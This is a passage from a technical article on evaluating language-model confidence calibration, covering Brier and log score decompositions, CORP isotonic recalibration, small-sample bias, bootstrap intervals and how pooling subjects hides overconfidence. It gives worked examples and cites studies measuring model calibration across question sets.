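| Step 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| Step 3 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |

The first step pools the second and third answers, and the second step pools the fifth and sixth. The fourth answer's value of 1 is then higher than the 0.50 of the pair after it, so the third step averages all three answers. The last row gives the recalibrated probabilities.

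The terms are then calculated from the mean scores as described earlier, using the method Dimitriadis and colleagues took from *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*. The original confidences have a Brier score of 0.227, the recalibrated ones 0.146, and a constant forecast of 62.5% has 0.234. So MCB is 0.227 − 0.146 = 0.081, DSC is 0.234 − 0.146 = 0.089 (calculated from unrounded scores), and UNC is 0.234. The same recalibrated probabilities can be used for the log score, which gives an MCB of 0.248, a DSC of 0.250 and a UNC of 0.662.

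*Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) splits MCB into an unconditional part, which is due to the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, and a conditional part, which is the rest. In the example, mean confidence is 77.4%, about 15 points above accuracy. Subtracting that gap from every confidence would improve the Brier score by 0.022. This is the unconditional part, and the remaining 0.059 of the MCB is conditional.

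With CORP, the three terms add up exactly, and MCB and DSC are never negative. No other non-decreasing recalibration would score better on the same answers under any proper scoring rule. CORP has no settings to choose, so analysts with the same data get the same result. If the observed frequencies already rise with confidence, CORP gives the same Brier terms as Murphy's formula. In simulations by Dimitriadis and colleagues, CORP estimated the true frequencies more accurately than every binning scheme they tried.

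Other recalibration methods lack some of these guarantees. Raghu and colleagues used a logistic curve in the study described earlier. Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, point out that a logistic curve generally can't leave calibrated forecasts unchanged, so its MCB can be negative. MCB can also be negative with kernel smoothing, which estimates the frequency at each confidence from a weighted average of nearby outcomes. A smoothed calibration error avoids sudden jumps at bin edges, but the analyst still has to decide how wide "nearby" is, which raises the same problem as choosing the number of bins.

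How much the method matters depends on the amount of data and the size of the effect. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to recalibrate three open models, using 2,000 test questions from each of three datasets. Its conclusions were the same with bins of equal width, bins with equal numbers of answers, and CORP's MCB.

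### When accuracy falls as confidence rises

CORP assumes that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. Suppose a model gives half of its answers 80% confidence and gets 80% of them right, and gives the other half 90% confidence and gets 60% of them right. Murphy's formula gives an MCB of 0.045 and a DSC of 0.010. CORP pools the two groups at 70%, so MCB falls to 0.035 and DSC to zero. Prati and Johari prove that CORP's two Brier terms are never larger than Murphy's.

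The lower DSC is a flaw only if the reversal is real. In a small sample the reversal is often noise, and smoothing it out is appropriate. In a large sample it may be a real feature of the model that a user could exploit, so CORP's curve is worth comparing with the raw frequencies. CORP also gives the fully reversed forecaster from the previous section a DSC of zero, which is more sensible than the maximum that Murphy's formula gives.

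### Optimism in small samples

CORP fits its curve to the same answers that it scores, so the curve follows some of the noise. In the example, based on three answers, the fitted curve assigns a 0% chance of being right to answers with 50% confidence and a 100% chance to those with 95% or more, so we shouldn't expect the recalibrated score of 0.146 on new questions. MCB and DSC are both calculated by subtracting that score, so both tend to be too high. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* (2011) shows that the usual decomposition also overstates how good a score recalibration could achieve.

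The fitted curve is therefore better for describing a model's errors than for correcting them. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use it this way in *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*. They trained classifiers on a model's activations to predict whether a passage answers a question. For one model, keeping the unhelpful passages in the training data gave a Brier score of 0.088, versus 0.106 without them. In the CORP decomposition, most of the difference came from DSC, which was 0.167 with the passages and 0.152 without, and MCB differed by only 0.002. Both classifiers were scored on the same 1,312 inputs, so much of the optimism should cancel in the comparison.

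*A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (Wüthrich, 2026) gives two formulas for MCB. The first is the difference in mean score between the stated and recalibrated probabilities, and the second is the average divergence between them. The two agree if the true recalibration curve is known. With an estimated curve they can differ a lot, and only the first makes the three terms add up. For the eight answers, the first gives 0.081 and the second 0.048, because within each pooled group the most confident answer was the wrong one.

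### Why small domains look worse calibrated

Even a perfectly calibrated model has a positive measured MCB. Suppose a model gives confidences very close to 80%, and every answer has an 80% chance of being right. In a bin of m answers, the fraction correct has mean 0.8 and variance 0.8 × 0.2/m. Because the model is calibrated, this variance is also the expected squared gap between its confidence and the fraction correct. With 100 questions in 10 equal bins, m is 10 and the expected MCB is 0.16/10 = 0.016, which is the true MCB of a model whose confidence is always off by about 13 points.

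In general, the expected MCB of such a model is

(number of bins) × a(1 − a)/(number of questions),

where a is its accuracy. CORP has a smaller bias in this case. If the confidences differ just enough to put the answers in order, its expected MCB is a(1 − a)(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)/n for n questions. The table gives both at 80% accuracy, with the equivalent constant gap in brackets.

| Questions | MCB with 10 bins | MCB with CORP |
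|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.032 (18 points) | 0.014 (12 points) |
| 100 | 0.016 (13 points) | 0.0083 (9 points) |
| 250 | 0.0064 (8 points) | 0.0039 (6 points) |
| 1,000 | 0.0016 (4 points) | 0.0012 (3 points) |

Small domains therefore look worse calibrated than large ones. Suppose a model is 80% accurate in both virology, with 100 questions, and law, with 1,000. It is perfectly calibrated in virology but overconfident by 10 points throughout law. With 10 bins, its expected MCB is 0.016 in virology and 0.0116 in law, so ranking the domains by measured MCB will probably put them in the wrong order.

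ECE has the same problem. With 100 questions in 10 bins, the calibrated model has an expected ECE of about 0.10. DSC is also biased: its expected value with 10 bins is 0.014, about 9% of UNC, even though the model's confidence carries no information about which answers are right.

### Correcting the bias

Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, found that the standard estimates overstate MCB, understate UNC, and can either overstate or understate DSC. They proved that no decomposition can remove the bias entirely and proposed one that reduces it.

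The correction estimates the noise in each bin and subtracts it from the squared gap between confidence and observed frequency. In a bin of m answers with observed frequency o, the estimated noise is o(1 − o)/(m − 1). Suppose a bin contains 10 answers with 80% confidence and 6 are right. The squared gap is 0.04, the estimated noise is 0.24/9 = 0.027, and the corrected value is 0.013. If 8 are right, the squared gap is zero and the corrected value is −0.018. The corrected MCB is the average of these values over bins, weighted by the number of answers. The correction also subtracts the same noise from DSC, with a small adjustment because the overall accuracy is an estimate too.

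A corrected MCB can be negative even though it estimates a squared quantity. If the true value is zero, an estimate that is right on average must sometimes fall below zero. Replacing negative values with zero brings back part of the bias.

The correction makes small and large domains comparable on average, but the estimates for small domains remain noisy. For the calibrated model with 100 questions, the standard deviation of the binned MCB is about 0.007. The correction can't recover information that binning has discarded, and it fails for bins with a single answer, where m − 1 is zero. It also doesn't apply directly to CORP, which uses the outcomes to form its groups.

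With any of these methods, simulation can check whether the observed MCB could be due to chance. The analyst keeps the model's confidences, draws new outcomes as if each confidence were the true probability, and computes MCB. Repeating this a thousand times shows the range of MCB values a perfectly calibrated model would have on that domain. If the observed MCB is higher than 95% of the simulated ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. Dimitriadis and colleagues use the same kind of simulation to draw bands around the diagonal of their calibration plots.

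### Intervals for the terms

The most common way to get an interval is the bootstrap. The analyst draws questions at random from the domain, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original, and recomputes the terms. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the values form the interval. To compare two confidence measures, the analyst uses the same resampled questions for both and calculates the difference. If several questions share a passage, or the model answers each question several times, the analyst has to resample whole groups, as Zhang and colleagues did with articles. Otherwise the interval will usually be too narrow.

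The bootstrap has a serious weakness when applied to MCB, because each resample adds new noise to the noise already in the data. For the calibrated model with 100 questions and 10 bins, the expected MCB is 0.016 in the original sample and about 0.03 in the resamples. Since uncorrected MCB can't be negative, its interval will almost always exclude zero, even for a perfectly calibrated model. An interval above zero is therefore not evidence of miscalibration, and the simulation described above is the better test.

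*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports intervals that may show this effect. It compared stated confidence, agreement between repeated answers, and a measure based on the model's internal states. For all three, the estimate was closer to the bottom of its interval than the top, as it would be if resampling had inflated the error. Stated confidence, for example, had an ECE of 0.036 with an interval from 0.024 to 0.061.

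The difference in ECE between the best and worst measures was 0.007, with an interval from −0.016 to 0.027, so the researchers could not rank the measures by calibration. Each measure's ECE also came from a somewhat different set of questions, which makes the values harder to compare. But in the Brier score decomposition, agreement between answers had more than twice the DSC of stated confidence.

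Dimitriadis and Puke recalibrate with a straight line instead of a flexible curve. A line overfits less and lets them derive intervals and tests from theory. In the example with 100 questions, fitting a line would give an expected MCB of about 0.003. But a line misses curved patterns, such as confidence that is accurate up to 90% and far too high above that. The usual normal approximation also fails when the true MCB or DSC is zero, so they treat that case separately.

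Dimitriadis and Puke's tests can find differences that a comparison of total scores misses. In surveys, professional forecasters of US inflation usually score better than consumers, but the difference is typically not statistically significant. In the tests, the two groups were similarly calibrated, but the professionals had significantly higher DSC.

### Confidences with only a few values

Stated confidences are often multiples of 5%, so the analyst can treat each distinct value as its own group. The three terms then add up exactly to the score. The bias remains, but it now depends on the number of distinct values instead of the number of bins. Some values may occur only once or twice, and those groups are almost pure noise. CORP pools them with their neighbours if their accuracy doesn't rise with confidence.

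Ordinary bins work badly with such data. Many confidences fall exactly on a bin edge, so the result can depend on whether the software puts 90% in the bin above or below. Bins with equal numbers of answers may be impossible if, for example, half of all answers have 95% confidence.

Models also sometimes fail to give a usable number for their confidence. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open model Qwen3-14B gave a usable confidence for 98% of its answers on one set of factual questions and only 72% on another. The paper computes each measure only on the answers with a usable confidence. If a model tends to leave out the number on harder questions, its results in a difficult domain will look better than they should.

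### Domains with few wrong answers

Discrimination compares right answers with wrong ones, so the precision of its estimate depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. Xi and colleagues tested another open model, Ministral-3-8B, on 1,000 questions from each of four datasets, with ten answers per question. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.669 ± 0.015 on the dataset where 66% of answers were right and 0.531 ± 0.040 on the one where 6% were right. The second result is compatible with no discrimination.

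The same thing happens when a model is nearly always right. If a domain has 100 questions, 20 answers are wrong, and confidence is unrelated to correctness, chance alone can move AUROC about 0.14 above or below 0.5 in 95% of samples. That range grows to about 0.26 either way with 5 wrong answers and about 0.41 with 2. When no answers are wrong, AUROC is undefined, and DSC and UNC are both zero.

High confidence is also hard to check in such a domain. If a model gives 99% confidence to 100 answers and all of them are right, its true accuracy could still be as low as 97%. Four errors would be fairly strong evidence of overconfidence, because a model whose true accuracy was 99% would make four or more errors only about 2% of the time.

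### What to report for each domain

A report on one domain should contain:

- the number of right and wrong answers, and the number with no usable confidence
- the confidence measure and how the answers were marked
- the Brier or log score with its MCB, DSC and UNC, the method used to estimate them, and the cap on confidences if there is one
- the MCB that a perfectly calibrated model would be expected to have with the same confidences and number of questions
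- intervals for the terms, and for any difference between models or confidence measures
- mean confidence minus accuracy, and AUROC, each with an interval.

Ideally, the evaluator also publishes the confidence and mark for every answer, so that others can recompute the terms with a different method.

Mean confidence minus accuracy is the most dependable of these figures in a small domain. It needs no bins or fitted curve, and it has no upward bias. At 80% accuracy, its 95% interval is about ±8 points with 100 questions and ±11 points with 50. In a domain with only a few dozen questions, it may be the only calibration figure worth reporting.

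## How pooling subjects hides overconfidence

An evaluator with only a few dozen questions per subject can pool the subjects and compute the terms once. The pooled estimates are much more precise, but they describe the subjects as a group. Overconfidence in one subject can cancel underconfidence in another, and a difference in accuracy between subjects can look like discrimination.

Two hypothetical models show both effects. Each answers equal numbers of mathematics and history questions. Each gets 60% of the mathematics questions and 100% of the history questions right, so its overall accuracy is 80%. Model A assigns 80% confidence to every answer. Model B assigns 60% to every mathematics answer and 100% to every history answer.

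| | MCB | DSC | UNC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, pooled | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Model A, mathematics | 0.04 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Model A, history | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Model B, pooled | 0 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Model B, mathematics | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Model B, history | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Model A's confidence is off by 20 percentage points in each subject, although the pooled figures make it look perfectly calibrated. A student who uses it only for mathematics expects 20 wrong answers in 100 and gets 40. Model B is calibrated in both subjects, but it gives every mathematics answer the same confidence, so the student can't tell which ones are wrong, even though its pooled DSC of 0.04 and pooled AUROC of 0.81 suggest that its confidence can help identify mistakes.

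### Three identities for the Brier score

A short calculation gives the size of both effects. As before, let p be a confidence and o the fraction correct among all answers with that confidence. Let o_d be the fraction correct among the answers with confidence p in domain d. Let a be the overall accuracy and a_d the accuracy in domain d. Every average below weights each domain by its share of the questions, and other weights would give different results.

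Within a domain, the squared gap between confidence and observed frequency is

(p − o_d)² = (p − o)² + (o − o_d)² + 2(p − o)(o − o_d).

Among answers with the same confidence, p and o are fixed and o_d averages to o, so the last term vanishes. This leaves

average within-domain MCB = pooled MCB + H, where H = average of (o_d − o)².

H is the hidden miscalibration. It is zero only if, at every confidence level, all domains have the same accuracy.

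For the base-rate term, the average of a_d(1 − a_d) is a minus the average of a_d². The average of a_d² is a² + V, where V is the between-domain spread, the average of (a_d − a)². So

pooled UNC = average within-domain UNC + V.

DSC is a variance of observed frequencies. In one domain it is the average of o_d² minus a_d². Averaged over domains, o_d² exceeds the pooled o² by H, and a_d² exceeds a² by V, which gives

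average within-domain DSC = pooled DSC + H − V.

H and V cancel in MCB − DSC + UNC, so pooling changes how the Brier score divides into terms but not the score itself. Model A has H = 0.04 and V = 0.04. Model B has the same accuracies and therefore the same V, but its H is zero.

Since H is an average of squares, pooling can only lower measured miscalibration or leave it unchanged. The size of H is almost impossible to infer from the pooled figures. Suppose a model gives every answer 80% confidence and gets 80% right overall, so its pooled MCB is zero. If its accuracy is 80% in every subject, H is also zero. But if it gets everything right in subjects that contain four fifths of the questions and everything wrong in the rest, H is 0.16.

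Pooling inflates discrimination whenever V is larger than H, as it is for Model B, and reduces it whenever H is larger. Suppose that in both law and history, a model gets 80% of the easier half of the questions right and 40% of the harder half, so it is 60% accurate in each subject. Its confidence on these halves is 90% and 70% in law but 70% and 50% in history. DSC is 0.04 in each subject. In the pooled data, the 70% confidence group contains both the harder law questions and the easier history questions, and DSC falls to 0.02 because V is zero and H is 0.02.

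H depends on the list of domains. Splitting law into contract law and criminal law can only raise H or leave it unchanged, so a value of H is hard to interpret without the list used to compute it.

### The same identities for the log score

The argument works for any proper score, with the divergence in place of the squared gap. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove a general version for two levels of information, where the more detailed level contains everything in the coarser one. If the coarser level is the confidence and the more detailed one is the confidence together with the domain, their theorem gives

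score = average of d(p, o) + average of d(o, o_d) + average of e(o_d).

For the log score, the middle term, H, is the mutual information between subject and correctness given the confidence. It measures how much someone who already knows the confidence would learn about correctness from the subject. V becomes the mutual information between subject and correctness without conditioning on the confidence. With these definitions, all three identities keep their form.

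For Model A, H and V are both 0.164 nats. The two subjects contribute unequally because the log score is more sensitive near 100%. The penalty for stating 80% is 0.105 nats in mathematics, where the true frequency is 60%, and 0.223 nats in history, where it is 100%. On the Brier score, the penalty is 0.04 in both subjects.

### Skill that comes from the mixture

Meteorologists encountered the problem of inflated discrimination long before language models. In *Measuring forecast skill*, Hamill and Juras (2006) imagined a planet with two islands where forecasters can know each island's climate but cannot predict its daily weather. Daily temperatures vary around a mean somewhat above zero on one island and equally far below zero on the other. Each forecast is a random draw from the climate of the island it is for, unrelated to the day's actual weather.

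Hamill and Juras simulated 40,000 days and scored forecasts of whether the temperature would exceed zero. Skill was zero within sampling error on each of the two islands separately, but it was positive in the pooled data and grew as the two climates moved apart. For example, if one island's mean is one standard deviation above zero and the other's is one below, the temperature exceeds zero on 84% of days on the first island and 16% on the second. The pooled base rate is 50%, and the forecasts get a Brier skill of about 0.46 because they reflect each island's climate.

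They found the same effect in real forecasts of winter rain over the United States. A standard score for yes-or-no forecasts was about 0.415 when they pooled all locations, but about 0.28 when they grouped locations by how often it rains and averaged the groups' scores. They also point out that pooling makes it harder to compare forecasting systems. As the differences between climates grow, every forecast that reflects them scores close to perfect, so a good system and a mediocre one get nearly the same score.

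One proposed remedy is to compare forecasts with a reference forecast that uses each location's base rate. For language models, this means dividing the Brier score by the average within-domain UNC instead of the pooled UNC. Model B's skill then drops from 0.25 to zero, and Model A's drops from zero to −0.33.

AUROC has no such simple identity, but counting the pairs of one correct and one wrong answer shows the effect of pooling. For Model B, 62.5% of these pairs match a correct history answer with a wrong mathematics answer, and the history answer always has the higher confidence. The other pairs are ties within mathematics, which count as half, so AUROC is 0.625 + 0.375/2 = 0.81. On a test with 57 subjects of equal size and difficulty, only one pair in 57 would come from the same subject. The pooled AUROC of a broad test therefore depends almost entirely on comparisons between answers from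 different subjects.

Model B's pooled DSC is still correct. Someone who sends the model a mixture of mathematics and history questions learns from its confidence that the history answers need no checking, but could have learned the same from a table of the model's accuracy by subject. Hamill and Juras advise checking, before any comparison, that a forecast based only on climate gets zero skill. An evaluator of language models can run the same check by replacing each confidence with the model's accuracy in that subject. The pooled DSC of this substitute is V, provided that subjects with the same accuracy count as one group. If the model's own pooled DSC is no higher than V, it does not show that the model's confidence separates right from wrong answers within subjects.

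### Grouping loss and multicalibration

H is part of the grouping term, the information lost when a question is reduced to one confidence number. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) calls this term the grouping loss and proves that any division of the cases into regions splits it into a part that the regions explain and a nonnegative remainder. H is the explained part when the regions are subjects.

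H is therefore a lower bound on the grouping loss. A large H shows that the confidence omits useful information, but a different division could still reveal a problem even when H is zero.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimated such lower limits for pretrained image and text classifiers and found grouping loss, notably on data unlike the training data. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) extended the idea to models that generate text.

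An analyst who looks only at confidence would therefore judge Model A calibrated and attribute the 0.04 in its score to a failure to distinguish mathematics from history. An analyst who also knows each question's subject would attribute the same 0.04 to miscalibration in both subjects. Ordinary recalibration can't help, because 80% is already the right value for the mixture, and no change it makes to the confidences can bring the average within-domain MCB below H.

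Computer scientists who study fairness have formalized calibration within groups. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) call a predictor multicalibrated if it is approximately calibrated on every group in a chosen collection. The groups may overlap, so a question about drug dosage could belong to both medicine and arithmetic. They worried about a lender that gives everyone in a poor community the same low probability of repaying a loan, which can be right on average but wrong for the many members who would repay. They therefore wanted calibration to hold for every group that an efficient program could identify from the data.

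If a model is perfectly multicalibrated on a list of subjects, its pooled MCB and H are both zero, but it can still discriminate well or poorly within each subject. Model B is perfectly multicalibrated, and the lender would be too if the whole community were the only group in the collection.

The approximate condition can also be loose for small subjects. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) uses a version that allows a group's MCB to be as large as a tolerance divided by the group's share of the data. With a tolerance of 0.0004, a subject with half of the questions can have an MCB as high as 0.0008, equivalent to a constant gap of about 3 points. A subject with 1% of the questions can have an MCB as high as 0.04, equivalent to a constant gap of 20 points.

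Overconfidence and underconfidence can also cancel out within a single subject. Fedorova and colleagues studied answers from Qwen3-8B, an open model that writes out its reasoning, and used a separate predictor to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. They had already calibrated the predictor by topic. Among computer security answers with predicted probabilities of 70% to 80%, the mean prediction was 76.1% and the accuracy was 74.7%. But accuracy was only 50.0% when the written reasoning included several plausible answers and 90.6% when it didn't, although the mean prediction was about 76% for both groups. These figures imply an H of roughly 0.04 within that one bin, as much as Model A has across two subjects.

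### Estimating H without mistaking noise for it

The identities hold exactly in any sample when confidences repeat, such as when they are multiples of 5%. They also hold exactly with CORP, the method based on isotonic regression, if H is the improvement in score from fitting a separate curve in each domain instead of one curve for all domains. H is then never negative, because the pooled curve is one of the curves that could be fitted in each domain.

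Binning is less safe because it can make H look positive when it is really zero. Suppose a model gives all its law answers 60% and all its history answers 90%, and is calibrated in both. A single bin from 50% to 100% combines them at a mean confidence of 75%. The two subjects' accuracies differ by 30 points, so H appears to be 0.0225 instead of zero. Perez-Lebel and colleagues show that binning always biases the grouping loss upward in this way, and they subtract an estimate of that bias.

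Small samples bias H upward too, for the reason that makes small domains look miscalibrated. If a model is perfectly calibrated everywhere, with confidences close to its accuracy a, the expected value of the measured H is

(number of domains − 1) × (number of bins) × a(1 − a)/(total number of questions).

With 57 subjects, 10 bins, 14,000 questions and 80% accuracy, the expected noise in H is 0.0064, the same value that an 8-percentage-point confidence error in every subject would produce. To estimate the noise in a measured H, an analyst can shuffle the subject labels among answers with the same confidence, recompute H, and repeat this a thousand times. Shuffling leaves the pooled results unchanged but removes any real link between subject and accuracy at a given confidence. Only the excess over the shuffled values is evidence of hidden miscalibration.

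### Fifty-seven subjects

Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024) give the best-known demonstration for language models in *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*. They measured the ECE of LLaMA-65B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The ECE for all subjects together was lower than the ECE for most of the individual subjects. They also show a mixture of five subjects on which a model's ECE was only 0.02. Each of the five had a higher ECE on its own, and the highest, for virology, was about 0.07, or 250% higher than the mixture's. They attribute the difference to overconfidence in some subjects offsetting underconfidence in others, and use it to motivate a method that adjusts confidence to the subject.

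This result is partly guaranteed, because if every subject uses the same bins, the pooled ECE can't be higher than the size-weighted average of the subjects' ECEs. Only the size of the gap is informative, and on MMLU much of it could be noise, because the test averages about 250 questions per subject. A perfectly calibrated model with 60% accuracy and confidences close to 60% would have an expected ECE of about 0.08 on 250 questions split evenly into ten bins, and about 0.01 on all 14,000. Its pooled ECE would therefore be lower than that of most subjects, even though it has no miscalibration to cancel out.

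Li and colleagues acknowledge that small samples make some of their MMLU curves jagged, but they report the same pattern on XNLI, where each domain has a larger sample. In XNLI, a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and each domain is a combination of language and genre. The XNLI result makes it more likely that the cancellation is real. Comparing ECEs doesn't measure how much cancellation there was, but an estimate of H with the noise removed would.

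### Searching for miscalibrated regions without subject labels

The inputs on which a model's confidence is wrong may not line up with subject labels. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) looked for groups of such inputs without using any such labels. They tested 12 base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions, from the Qwen, Ministral, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Three of the four datasets were multiple-choice tests: MMLU, its harder successor MMLU-Pro, and the medical test MedMCQA. The fourth, HH-RLHF, contains pairs of chatbot replies, and the confidence was the model's probability that people had preferred the first reply.

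The method starts from each answer's residual, which is the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if not) minus the confidence. A single residual is mostly noise, but the average over similar questions shows whether the model is overconfident (negative) or underconfident (positive) on them. Deciding which questions are similar is difficult, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar train a small neural network that maps the language model's activations for each question to a point in a new space. The training favors arrangements in which the local averages are far from zero, so that overconfident and underconfident questions end up in different neighborhoods and their residuals no longer cancel. A penalty on sparse neighborhoods keeps the network from isolating single questions and fitting noise.

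The network was trained on 80% of the questions, tuned on another 10% and evaluated on the remaining 10%. For each test question, the local average used only training questions. In an artificial dataset with three clusters, one overconfident, one underconfident and one calibrated, the pooled calibration plot looked nearly perfect. The method's estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true errors.

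For the language models, the overconfident region contained the questions where confidence was an estimated 5 points or more too high, and the underconfident region contained those where it was at least 5 points too low. In 18 of the 48 combinations of model and dataset, the calibration error, measured with a smoothed version of ECE, was at least 0.06 higher in the worse of the two regions than on the whole test set. In those 18 cases, the worse region contained 41% of the test questions on average.

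The search could produce such gaps by chance, since it looks for bad regions and then reports the worse of two. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this by shuffling the outcomes in the training data for six of the combinations, 20 times each, and repeating the whole search. The real gap was larger in all six. For Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU, it was 0.124, compared with an average shuffled gap of 0.025. For Qwen3-8B on HH-RLHF, it was 0.135, compared with 0.063. But 0.063 is above the threshold of 0.06, so the search itself may account for much of the gap in a few of the 18 cases. The test also covered only combinations in which the researchers had already found substantial variation.

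HH-RLHF is already divided into questions about helpfulness and questions about harmlessness. Grouping Qwen3-8B's results this way hid the opposing errors that appeared in the learned regions. An H computed from ready-made labels can therefore be much too low.

In several model families, the variation in calibration across questions increased with model size. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest that larger models may improve unevenly, so that confidence comes to match accuracy in some areas while errors persist or grow in others. They tested no model above 14 billion parameters, so the trend may not continue to the largest current systems. If it does, pooled calibration figures will become less informative as models improve.

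They also used the local averages to correct each confidence, and compared this with two standard corrections. Temperature scaling makes all confidences more or less extreme by one fitted factor. Isotonic regression fits the non-decreasing curve described earlier. Both improved calibration overall, but their effect within the regions was inconsistent, and they often worsened calibration on the well-calibrated questions. The identities predict this, because both methods give equal confidences the same correction and so can reduce pooled MCB but not H. The local correction lowered the error in both the overconfident and underconfident regions and left calibration on the well-calibrated questions about the same. Its advantage over isotonic regression in the worst region was largest where calibration varied most.

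### Overconfidence on six question sets

Michael and colleagues give figures for each of the six question sets in their study. The table shows averages over their 11 models, each counted equally.

| Question set | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles from a law school admission test) | 58.6% | 84.0% | +25.5 |
| HaluEval (judging whether a supplied answer is true) | 52.1% | 68.9% | +16.8 |
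| BoolQ (true-or-false trivia) | 82.0% | 92.4% | +10.5 |
| LifeEval (guessing a person's age at death) | 53.4% | 60.6% | +7.2 |
| SciQ (science trivia) | 96.2% | 91.0% | −5.2 |
| SAT-EN (reading comprehension) | 94.4% | 82.0% | −12.4 |

These errors can cancel in a real model much as they do in Model A. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was overconfident by 12 points on BoolQ and underconfident by 14 points on SAT-EN. On a test with equal numbers of questions from each, its mean confidence would be within a point of its accuracy. Its pooled MCB might still not be close to zero, because errors cancel in MCB only among answers with the same confidence, and the model was generally more confident on BoolQ.

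Averaging over models can hide as much as averaging over subjects. The table's 25.5 points for LSAT-AR is an average over two groups of models with very different overconfidence. Four of the 11 models got more than 95% right, and their overconfidence ranged from −15 to +4 points. The other seven got between 29% and 45% right and were overconfident by 41 points on average.

Dilution can also hide a poorly calibrated subject, even without cancellation. If MCB is 0.04 in a subject with a tenth of the questions and zero in all the others, the average within-domain MCB is only 0.004, so adding H to the pooled figure won't reveal the problem. In *I-CALM* (2026), GPT-4o mini had similar calibration in most subjects of MMLU-Pro, but notably higher Brier scores and ECE in law and engineering. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) used questions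 from six domains, including some where nearly all answers were correct. It averaged the domains' results instead of pooling the questions, because the easy domains would otherwise dominate and mask poor calibration in the harder ones. Dilution is a reason to publish each subject's terms as well as H.

### Is it only difficulty?

A skeptic could reply that these differences mostly reflect how hard the questions are, not what subject they cover. If a model's confidence barely changes from question to question, the model will look overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists have long observed this pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect.

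The identities show what the skeptic's account would imply. If confidence is constant, the fraction correct at that confidence is the accuracy in each subject, so H equals V, as for Model A, and all the differences in accuracy between subjects become hidden miscalibration. If confidence follows those differences perfectly, as for Model B, H is zero.

Noise can also create a false hard-easy effect. If the model is unlucky in a subject, the subject will look harder and the model will look more overconfident. LifeEval avoids this because Michael and colleagues calculated the true chance of success from official life tables. They varied the difficulty by changing the person's age and sex and the permitted margin of error, and measured how much overconfidence rose as the best achievable chance of success fell. If this slope is 1, confidence doesn't respond to difficulty at all, and if it is 0,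 confidence responds fully.

The average slope was 0.73 for the six chat models and 0.17 for the five reasoning models, which were trained to work through a problem before answering. DeepSeek-R1 had a slope of 0.053, while Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, meaning its confidence was essentially constant. Some models may have done well because they had memorized the life tables. A judging model found strong evidence of this in 71.5% of DeepSeek-R1's responses, but in only one of 751 responses from Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose slope was 0.18.

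For some models, knowing the subject adds little to predictions of calibration error once accuracy is known. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested physics, chemistry and biology at high school, college and expert level. When Llama-3-70B simply stated its confidence, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 2 points in high school biology, where it got 90% right, and 51 points in expert chemistry, where it got 31% right. Its mean confidence must have been around 90% in high school biology and no more than about 81% in expert chemistry, a drop of some 10 points while accuracy fell by 59. In the four categories where its accuracy was between 53% and 60%, ECE was between 28 and 33 points regardless of the science.

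How researchers ask for confidence also affects calibration. Xu and colleagues also had models look at ten questions and estimate, without answering, how many they could get right. In expert chemistry, this reduced GPT-4o's ECE from 48.5 to 16.1 points, with nearly the same accuracy. Its confidence must have dropped from about 84% to 54% or less.

Difficulty can't explain all the differences in overconfidence, however. If it did, a model would be about equally overconfident on any two sets where it is equally accurate, and it would never be more confident on the set where it does worse. The results of Michael and colleagues contradict both predictions. All 11 models were less accurate but more confident on BoolQ than on SAT-EN. The question format may be partly responsible, since the models gave a single probability for a true-or-false answer on BoolQ but divided their probability among four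 options on SAT-EN. But SciQ also has four options, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 was 8 points more confident on SciQ than on SAT-EN, though it was about as accurate (97% against 98%).

DeepSeek-R1 is a clearer example. It got 95% right on LSAT-AR and 94% on SAT-EN, but it was overconfident by 4 points on LSAT-AR and underconfident by 7 on SAT-EN. The samples are small (86 and 173 questions), but chance is an unlikely explanation, because the model's stated confidences implied fewer than one error on LSAT-AR and about 22 on SAT-EN, and it made 4 and 10. The LSAT-AR logic puzzles don't make every model overconfident, since GPT-o3 got 97% of them right and was underconfident by 15 points.

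Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested base models partly because their confidences spread over a wide range, and still found large regions of overconfidence and large regions of underconfidence. The cause may often be a feature of the individual question rather than its subject. Fedorova and colleagues calibrated their predictor without using the topics, relying only on features of the model's reasoning, such as whether it expressed doubt or revised an earlier claim. Calibration across topics still improved substantially.

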